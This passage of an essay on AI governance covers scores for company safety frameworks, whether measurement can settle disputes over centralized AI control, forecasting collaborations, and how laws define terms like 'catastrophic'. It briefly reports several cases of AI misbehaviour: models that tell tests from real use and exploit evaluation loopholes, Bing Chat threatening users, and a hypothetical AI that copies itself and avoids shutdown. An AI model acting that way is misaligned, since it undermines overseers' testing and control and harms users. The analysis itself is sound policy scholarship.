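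Under the Code, each company defines its own risk levels, with no common limit like the one in aviation. It may express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate", in a table of likelihood against impact, or in numbers. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that there is no agreement on what the state of the art is. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in many ways that nobody has thought of. Two companies could both follow the Code carefully and accept quite different levels of risk.

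### How the company frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), which scored each of the twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for addressing it moderately, and up to 100% for meeting the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment.

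One researcher scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those for governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by how important it thought they were and gave the four areas equal weight in the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
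| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The risk analysis and evaluation area includes a score for whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the rest scored lower. Most companies at least roughly described the harms they want to prevent. xAI refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI treats a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, and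 no other company combines severity with probability. No company explains in its framework how it chose its tolerance, and almost all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about it.

These scores measure what companies have written down. A company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. Some details are out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they scored. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

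The ranking also depends on the researchers' choices. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the papers by Stelling, Ziosi and Jackson and their colleagues, so the three papers are not fully independent.

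The finding about risk tolerance does not depend much on the weights, because anyone can check whether the frameworks state a probability. It also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. If a company has never said how much risk it accepts, it would be hard to prove that it accepted too much.

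## Whether measurement can settle disputes over centralized control of AI

Few AI developers state how much risk they accept. Some people think this matters less than it seems for the larger dispute over whether a few actors or many should control advanced AI. On their view, nearly everyone wants to avoid both epidemics and tyranny, and people take different sides because they have different estimates of how likely each is. Better estimates should therefore bring them together. The argument runs:

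1. People disagree about centralizing control of AI because they disagree about how large certain dangers are.
2. Researchers can measure those dangers in terms that both sides accept.
3. Once both sides accept the measurements, the measurements determine which arrangement is better.
4. So measuring the dangers would settle the dispute.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each is true of some disputes and false of others.

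Much of the dispute over GLM-5.3 is about how great the danger is. Wiblin and Lambert made opposite predictions about how much harm would follow if Mythos fell into the wrong hands. But some people take a side for reasons that an ordinary change in the estimates would not affect. A programmer may believe that a government has no more business licensing software than licensing newspapers, and a socialist may believe that no private company should own so important a technology, however safe it is. They might give way if the danger were great enough, as many defenders of free speech accept some limits in wartime, but learning that a risk was 4% rather than 2% probably wouldn't change their minds.

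### Weighing two dangers

Most people in the dispute care about consequences, and for them the choice involves at least two dangers. Suppose, with invented figures, that central control carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, and a 6% chance that whoever is in control abuses that power. Suppose also that dispersed control carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of abuse.

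A constitutional lawyer thinks catastrophe and abuse of power are equally bad and gives each a weight of 10. A public health official also gives catastrophe a weight of 10 but gives abuse of power only 5, because people can sometimes throw out a bad government but cannot bring back the dead. Each multiplies the chance of each harm by its weight and adds the results.

| | Central control | Dispersed control | Better option |
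|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer (abuse weighted 10) | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | Dispersed |
| Official (abuse weighted 5) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | Central |

The two accept the same four figures and have done the same arithmetic correctly, and they still choose differently.

Suppose better research shows that the chance of catastrophe under dispersed control is only 2%, the same as under central control. The lawyer's total for dispersed control falls to 0.4, against 0.8 for central control, and the official's falls to 0.3, against 0.5. Both now favour dispersed control, as would anyone else who gives any weight to abuse of power, because dispersed control is no worse on catastrophe and better on abuse.

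Measurement can therefore settle some disputes without anyone changing their values. With the other three figures fixed, the lawyer prefers central control only if the chance of catastrophe under dispersed control is above 6%, and the official prefers it once that chance is above 4%. They disagree only when the chance is between 4% and 6%, like the two evaluators with different thresholds for calling a model dangerous. People whose weights were further apart would disagree over a wider range. The measurements also have to be fairly precise, since an estimate of 3% to 7% would leave both the lawyer and the official unsure.

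Researchers can also find an arrangement that neither of them had considered. If giving each new model to defenders some months before everyone else carried a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of abuse, both would prefer it to either original option.

The example leaves out a good deal. The harms may fall on different people, since a government that abuses its power often starts with its critics, while an epidemic can kill anyone. The lawyer and the official also could not have written down 6% and 2% without first agreeing on what counts as an abuse of power.

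### Words for power

"Abuse of power" is a thick term because it both describes a use of power and condemns it. Suppose a government runs the only laboratory with the most capable models and cuts off a newspaper's access during an election, citing a risk of disinformation. Its supporters think it has protected the vote, and its opponents think it has silenced a critic. An investigator who had every email could establish what the officials did and why. But to decide whether to count the cutoff as an abuse, she would still have to judge whether protecting the vote justified it.

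Calling an arrangement "democratic oversight" both describes and praises it. If six legislators are briefed on a state AI project and may not tell anyone what they heard, some people will say the project is under democratic oversight. Others will say it isn't, because they expect oversight to give voters a chance to object. A researcher can count the briefings, but she needs a view about what democracy requires to decide whether any number of them amounts to democratic oversight.

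Even "concentration", which looks easier to measure, requires someone to decide which shares to count. Competition authorities often measure it by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares. Four companies with 25% each score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. This table uses invented figures for the same four companies.

| | A | B | C | D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
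| Share of computing power | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5,200 |
| Share of users | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2,500 |

People who worry that one company will build an overwhelmingly capable system before anyone can respond will measure concentration by computing power, while those who worry about who influences what the public reads will measure it by users. Neither measure shows who can switch the systems off, which may matter most to people who fear the state. The word "concentration" also tends to imply criticism. Opponents of a single national project might call it a concentration of power, while its supporters would call it coordination.

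There are far fewer tests for these terms than for weapons uplift, partly because researchers can't randomly assign countries to have a state monopoly on AI. Political scientists ask experts to score governments on press freedom, the independence of the courts and similar matters. But those scores describe existing governments, and the state or international AI project in dispute doesn't exist. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to quantify the risks of AI, but their agenda covers only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI systems.

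A debate that relies on measurement may therefore favour whatever is easy to count. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from research on prejudice in language models. Researchers can easily spot openly hostile statements about a group of people and train a model not to make them. The same model may still describe different groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect and so more likely to be neglected.

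Something similar could happen to the lawyer and the official. Suppose researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe very precisely, but nobody estimates the chance of abuse because nobody can agree how. A government that decides "on the evidence" will then compare 2% with 5% and choose central control. Omitting abuse has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, which neither the lawyer nor the official would accept. The bias can also run the other way. A government that compared the revenue from open models with the harm they had so far caused might favour dispersed control because most of the feared harm had not happened yet.

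### The American review of open weights

In 2024 the US government proposed something close to the measurement argument as a way of making policy. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which considered whether to restrict models with open weights. According to the news site FedScoop, the agency found that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

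NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, while keeping the option of restricting some open weights later. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the review, officials would evaluate the evidence by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, and by developing benchmarks and definitions for deciding when to act. They could then restrict access or find other ways to reduce the risk.

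Researchers have since measured that lag at about four months for GLM-5.3. Views have also converged somewhat, since Anthropic and Lambert both thought GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold, though they disagreed about its release.

But a four-month lag doesn't imply a policy. A supporter of restrictions can say that four months is too short for hospitals to repair their software before criminals have a comparable tool. An opponent can reply that if a Chinese company needs only four months to catch up, restricting open releases by American companies would achieve little and leave small security teams without good models. Both are using the figure correctly. Part of their disagreement is factual, such as how quickly hospitals can make repairs, and researchers could investigate it. The rest is about how much access to give up for a delay, and measuring the lag more exactly wouldn't settle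 that.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

People who disagree about the largest dangers have also tried to find out together what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that the institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a question work on it together. The institute recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. It defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world's economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

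Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The concerned group consisted of specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The table gives the median for each group.

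| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap hardly closed, even though the groups could summarize each other's arguments well. They also agreed that very powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

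Participants looked for cruxes, questions that they could mostly answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both the sceptics and the concerned participants considered this relevant, but the institute calculated that learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical member of each group from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

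Even a good crux may change people's estimates only a little. In the institute's illustration, a sceptic who starts at 1% rises to about 3.4% if a warning sign appears and falls to about 0.4% if it doesn't. Either way, the sceptic remains far below someone at 25%.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

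This is some evidence against the premise that researchers can measure the dangers in terms both sides accept, at least for the most extreme dangers. But the study was small and took place in 2023, before most of the recent evidence about AI systems appeared. The figure for how far the crux would close the gap is also a forecast of how people would react. Evidence about cyberattacks arrives much faster than evidence about extinction, so measurement may work better for disputes about cyberattacks.

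The forecasts also depended on expected policy. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A person who expects governments to respond well will estimate a smaller danger and may then see less need for a strong response. Two people could therefore report different risks because they expect different policies, so people cannot first agree on a single estimate and then use it to settle which policy to choose.

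Some definitions also raised questions of value. The institute conceded that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

The results are less discouraging than the gap suggests. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including severe declines in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. One sceptic also thought policymakers should respond the same way whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. If that is right, people who disagree widely about the size of a danger can still agree on how to respond, because both estimates are far above the level at which they would act.

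### Agreeing on policy first

A later attempt supports that idea. In April 2025 two widely read works made opposite forecasts. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass humans, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology later discussed why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two. In July 2025, authors from both sides spent a two-day workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise found none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

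Both sides thought that developers of the most advanced models should have to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should test the models, and that the law should protect whistleblowers. They also thought that governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry, and that AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Both thought it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

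So the two sides could agree on what to do about the danger without first agreeing on its size. But none of the eleven points covers whether governments should license developers or restrict open weights, or whether one national project would be better than many competing companies. The agreed policies mostly produce information, which is useful both to people who want central control and to people who fear it.

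The authors also expected to agree on many future measurements but interpret them differently. They thought AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kapoor and Narayanan think such benchmarks are poor guides to whether AI can do the corresponding jobs, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other authors put more trust in some of the benchmarks. They gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which in the article means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The two sides were working together on measures that would show sooner which forecast was right.

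*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on how broadly a system performs, on psychological tests or on how efficiently it learns new skills did not, and the economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody should expect more evidence about capabilities to end the dispute. The scoring was the author's own, and others have yet to repeat it, but the general point doesn't depend on the scores. A law that put "AGI" under state control would need to choose a definition, and each side would have reason to prefer the one that brought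 the law into force when that side wanted.

Disagreement also continued about dangers that nobody has yet observed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which represents the *AI 2027* side, rejects the idea that policymakers can identify a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. People who use "speculative" this way are describing the evidence for a danger and also implying that the danger deserves less attention.

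### Who has to wait for the evidence

Most of these disagreements concern what policymakers should do before they have good evidence. Academics argued about this directly after California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, in 2024. In the debate over the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it, and several members of Congress from California objected that the evidence for the most extreme dangers it was meant to address was weak.

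Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" rules only when the evidence meets a high standard. They thought major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They called for research into marginal risk, more transparency from companies and early-warning systems. They also proposed a blueprint that would match future conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely those conditions were could still work on it.

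The blueprint is a good idea, and it shows why the premise that measurements fix the choice is too strong. Without knowing the chance of catastrophe under dispersed control, the lawyer and the official in the earlier example could sign a plan to disperse control if that chance is below 4% and centralize it if the chance is above 6%. They could not complete the plan for the range in between, because there they would disagree about what to do even if they knew the chance.

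Casper and colleagues replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on launch in 1986, and a craft that fails on one flight in four still has a 7.5% chance of completing nine in a row. Casper and colleagues pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They also objected that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to companies, which the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check its argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

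Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. But they think poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence. Process rules govern how developers work, as nutrition labelling rules do for food companies. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

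The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also wanted companies to be more open and thought a registry of capable models might help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a later work by some of the same researchers, narrows the gap further by counting modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harms. This partly answers the complaint that evidence-based policy ignores dangers with no precedent.

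The distinction between process and substance only partly helps with the dispute over control. Licensing developers or banning open weights would be substantive, so Casper and colleagues would accept a lack of good evidence as a reason not to do either soon. They describe the downside of process rules, some unnecessary paperwork, as practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. Someone who fears the state may disagree, because a government that wanted to take control could use a register of every advanced model to see who is building what.

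Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair reply to companies that simply dislike regulation, but it doesn't reassure people who worry that officials would misuse the register without persuading anyone. Whether registration is a minor burden therefore depends on how likely that abuse is, which is hard to measure, and how bad it would be.

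A legislature that waits for better evidence will pass fewer needless rules but may let a disaster happen. Rudner argued that scientists face the same choice when they decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that the answer depends on how bad each error would be. Requiring policy to follow the evidence therefore cannot settle how much evidence is enough.

### Reporting without recommending

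More than 100 experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, but it deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. The division the United States made in 1983 between assessing risks and managing them rested on much the same idea.

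Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor belong to the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. People who argue in public about when to regulate can evidently work together on describing the evidence. That makes the first half of the measurement argument more plausible, since a government that distrusts one side's figures may trust figures from a group that includes both sides.

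The writers still had to choose what to include. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out subjects the 2025 edition covered, including privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus partly because uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and other bodies cover the broader concerns. The section on risks has chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy, among others, but no separate chapter on concentration of power. India's technology minister nevertheless lists it in his foreword among the impacts the edition reviews.

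Measurement has also become less reliable, according to Bengio and colleagues. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so pre-release testing may miss a dangerous capability.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which mistake is worse. This is consistent with its aim of summarizing the evidence without recommending policies, but a government has to decide which mistake is worse before it can use the evidence to choose a policy.

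Readers sometimes mistake a description for advice. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), reports that the experts recommend combining several kinds of safeguard. This misreads a finding that several safeguards work better than one as advice to use several, which is an easy mistake because almost everyone wants to reduce the risk of AI-assisted attacks. A finding about central control would be harder to turn into advice, because people who accepted it could still want different things.

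### What the theories of thick concepts imply

The strength of the measurement argument depends partly on how thick concepts work. If a thick term splits into a neutral description and an attitude, as Hare thought, researchers could in principle agree on the description of "abuse of power" and count the cases that fit it. The lawyer and the official would then accept the same 6% and 2%, and would disagree only about how bad abuse was.

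Elstein and Hurka's version of separability helps less. If "abuse of power" works like "distributively just", the term does not specify which features make a use of power an abuse, so researchers must decide which features are bad before they can count abuses. The lawyer might count the government's action against the newspaper as an abuse while the official does not, so they would start with different estimates of how likely abuse is. They could agree to count something narrower, such as cases in which a government cuts off a critic's access without a court order, but the lawyer might object that this misses every abuse a court had approved.

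If the facts and values in "abuse of power" were inseparable, no neutral description would match the term, so no checklist could replace judgement. An estimate might still be possible, because a panel of the kind of experts Williams described might judge cases consistently even if they could not write down a rule. But on his view the panel could settle the question only for people who share its idea of legitimate government. Others could still argue with it, as Putnam would insist. Both sides could also keep measuring deaths, break-ins and anything else they can describe without the disputed words.

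Väyrynen's view leaves more room for measurement. If the condemnation in "abuse of power" is only a background assumption, a researcher can set it aside and report how often the conduct it describes occurs. But if what counts as abuse varies with the context, as he thinks it does for cruelty, two researchers could use the same phrase and count different things. Readers can also easily accept a background assumption without noticing it. A minister who reads that "concentration" has risen by a fifth may assume this is bad, although the researchers have not argued that it is.

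None of these views supports the premise that agreed measurements would determine the choice. The lawyer and the official could avoid thick terms by defining catastrophe as more than a million deaths and abuse as ten years without a national election. Anyone could recognize either event without approving or disapproving of it. But if the chance of catastrophe were still 2% under central control and 5% under dispersed control, and the chance of abuse 6% and 2%, the lawyer would still prefer dispersed control and the official central control.

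## Ways to use value-laden terms openly in AI rules

The lawyer and the official weigh catastrophe and abuse of power differently, but they would have to live under the same law. Someone therefore has to decide what words like "catastrophic" and "dangerous" will mean in that law, without presenting the choice as a scientific finding. Lawmakers can stipulate a meaning. Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed other methods, including redesigning the concept, developing its measure with the people it affects, and making public discussion part of the analysis.

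### Fixing a definition

The first method, which Carnap called explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), is to replace a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. His example was "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, because they could state more general truths about those animals. Carnap thought a good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. He thought it could be more or less useful, but not true or false.

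Lawmakers do something similar when they attach numbers to harm. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Someone who did not care about the victims, like McDowell's outsider, could still apply these numbers.

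But somebody had to choose the threshold of 50. A California Assembly committee analysed what was apparently an earlier draft of the same bill, in which the figure was 100. An attack that injured 80 people would be a catastrophe under the law but not under the draft. No test of a model could have shown legislators which figure was right, because that depends on how bad they think 80 injuries are compared with the burden the law puts on developers.

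New York's legislature also chose 100 people when it passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The state later revised the act along Californian lines, so that figure may not be in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's bill differed from California's in more than the number. It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compared the Californian law with New York's bill as it then stood.

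Some of the judgements in SB 53 are harder to notice than the figure of 50. A serious injury counts the same as a death. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped with 5,000 separate frauds costing $2 billion in total would not qualify. The definition sets a number for the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable and material". It therefore leaves open whether a one-in-100,000 chance of a model helping to kill a million people is material. Amazon's term "material uplift" similarly left open how much help was too much.

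The European Union's AI Act relies on a quantity that is easier to check. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, including those spent on later modifications. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the strictest European rules for general-purpose models but outside the Californian law. The model would be equally dangerous in both places, but the legislatures set different thresholds partly because they disagree about how many developers to burden to catch a dangerous model.

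The main weakness of explication is that people may forget that they have changed the subject. P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that an exact scientific substitute doesn't answer the questions people asked about the everyday concept. Someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous learns little from the fact that its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, yet "systemic risk" sounds like an answer. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) make a related complaint in *Democratising Measurement*. They accept turning thick concepts into technical terms in highly theoretical work, but they think that in research close to policy it lets scientists avoid their responsibility to anticipate misuse. Legislators could easily meet part of this objection by publishing their reasons for choosing 50 alongside the number.

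### Redesigning the concept

Other philosophers ask what a concept is for and then look for the version that would best serve that purpose, a method they call conceptual engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this method to the concept of AI safety. They want a version that explains why the field's central projects belong together and that helps to reduce the harm AI does. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

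They expect many researchers to agree with this in principle, but argue that the field often works with a narrower concept. Some people in the field treat AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

Against those who count only future catastrophes as AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text developers trained them on. Experiments also have to use current models, so if only future catastrophes counted, two teams could run nearly the same experiment and only the team that connected its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting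 effective regulation today.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make a broader argument about research communities organized around each concept. They argue that a community that ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent will prevent more harm than one that also requires projects to concern catastrophes or use engineering methods. This is nearly true by construction. But real funders don't know how much harm a project would prevent, and a group that specializes in catastrophes might do more good than one that spreads its attention, especially if other people already work on the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it wouldn't have more merit than other work.

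Their concept would include research on bias, misinformation, invasions of privacy, damage to democratic processes and the private concentration of power. It would leave out work that serves other values, such as transparency for its own sake, justice for people AI has already harmed, and using AI to help people flourish. It would also leave out many questions about power and legitimacy, which they think people do not naturally describe as reducing harm.

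Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety matters for the dispute over centralized control. Suppose one company controls the most capable models. Under their definition, research on how to stop it from ruining its competitors would count as AI safety, but whether any company should hold that much power, even if it treated everyone well, would mostly fall outside the field. A committee that consulted only experts on AI safety in this sense could miss the main objection of people who fear central control on principle.

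The weak point of the redesigned concept is the word "harm". Möller thinks that calling an effect a harm already evaluates it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede something close to this when they note that work in AI safety takes it for granted that an outcome is harmful, and that arguments against such an assumption often fall outside the field. If a chatbot persuaded many of its users to leave their church, some people would call that a harm and others a liberation. The redesigned concept gives researchers a reason to care which of them is right, but no way to decide.

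### Mixed claims

Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, would keep the contested words and set conditions for trusting claims that contain them. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed, because researchers had to decide what well-being is before they could measure it. "Access to this model gives novices meaningful uplift" is mixed in the same way.

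How researchers define a value-laden term can determine what they find. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether economic growth makes people better off may therefore depend on which of the two a researcher decides to call well-being.

Alexandrova worries about two mistakes. Researchers may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have chosen a standard at all. A civil servant told her of a British Treasury economist who had declared, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She proposes three rules:

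1. State the value judgements built into the measures and methods, and acknowledge the alternatives.
2. Check whether the finding holds whichever of those judgements people prefer.
3. If it doesn't, let the relevant parties, including the people the research will affect, settle the choice by public deliberation.

The second rule could spare AI developers much argument. Suppose a trial showed that a model raised novices' success at a dangerous task from 5% to 60%. That twelvefold increase, a gain of 55 points, would exceed the fivefold limit, Anthropic's 2.8-fold limit and the ten-point limit of Gupta and colleagues, so nobody would need to decide which limit was best. When a result exceeds some limits but not others, as happened for one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a developer would have to go on to the third rule.

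Ernest Nagel, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, had a simpler remedy, in which scientists leave the value judgement to others and report what follows from each definition, as in "If well-being means life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers it." Alexandrova objects that scientists still have to choose which definitions to study, and that value judgements recur at every later stage of the research. She also thinks this division of labour wastes scientists' knowledge. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to children's well-being because they have seen how growing up in institutions harms orphans.

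Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends Nagel's remedy. He suggests that researchers could use the definition most members of a community accept, or report how many people accept each one. Officials who choose the values could ask scientists for advice, so scientists' knowledge would still be used. A conditional statement also keeps readers from overlooking the definition, because it includes the definition.

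I think Peters is right about laboratories, because a company that reports "If meaningful uplift means a doubling, this model does not provide it" misleads no one. But I think Alexandrova is right about rules, because a regulator has to decide whether the company must add safeguards. That decision commits her to one definition of meaningful uplift for everyone the rule affects, so she needs a defensible way to choose it.

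### Developing a measure with the people it affects

In what Alexandrova and Fabian call co-production, researchers share the power to define a thick concept with other people who have a stake in it, and everyone contributes what they know best. Alexandrova and Fabian divide measurement into three stages: deciding what the concept covers, choosing indicators and a scale to represent it, and writing procedures for collecting the data. Members of the public know most about the first stage, from experience. Academics know about the first two, and the officials or charity workers who would use the measure know whether the procedures will work.

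They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial difficulty and wanted to know whether its work helped its clients to "thrive". The project went through several steps:

1. Turn2us sent a survey about thriving to readers of its newsletter, and 1,550 people who used its services replied. The survey also asked what others misunderstand about people in their circumstances.
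2. A working group formed with equal representation for people who had experienced financial insecurity, Turn2us staff and academics.
3. Members interviewed one another, each speaking to at least one person from each of the other two groups. The academics looked for themes in the 23 interviews, and the whole group debated and revised the results.
4. The charity's board commented on the group's theory, and 12 more people with experience of hardship examined it at a workshop. Most of their suggestions concerned its wording.
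5. Turn2us put the final report to its newsletter readers for endorsement.

The project paid participants who were not academics or staff at a rate equivalent to the London living wage, planned to credit them as co-authors, and used a written agreement to stop anyone from dominating the discussion. By the time Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their article, it had produced an agreed account of thriving and some possible survey questions, but not a validated scale. The charity had found that one ready-made questionnaire was too burdensome for people desperate for money, and that standard well-being questions were not sensitive enough to the effects of its help. It planned to develop measures for each of its activities as it went along.

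This is an achievement, but an AI threshold is a harder case. Turn2us could find its clients through a newsletter, but an epidemic could harm almost anyone, and the future victims of an AI-assisted attack do not know who they are. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not suit large and varied populations, and point to national consultations instead. Britain's Office for National Statistics ran one between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure the country's well-being. It handled disagreements among experts partly by including as many indicators as it practically could, from happiness to life expectancy. A threshold leaves less room for such compromise, because a model either crosses it or does not.

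Co-production looks more promising for narrower AI rules. Hospital security staff, maintainers of open-source software and small security firms are easy to identify, and they are harmed most when developers restrict hacking tools or release them too freely. They could help define a "severe" cyberattack without seeing dangerous technical details.

### Deliberation joined to analysis

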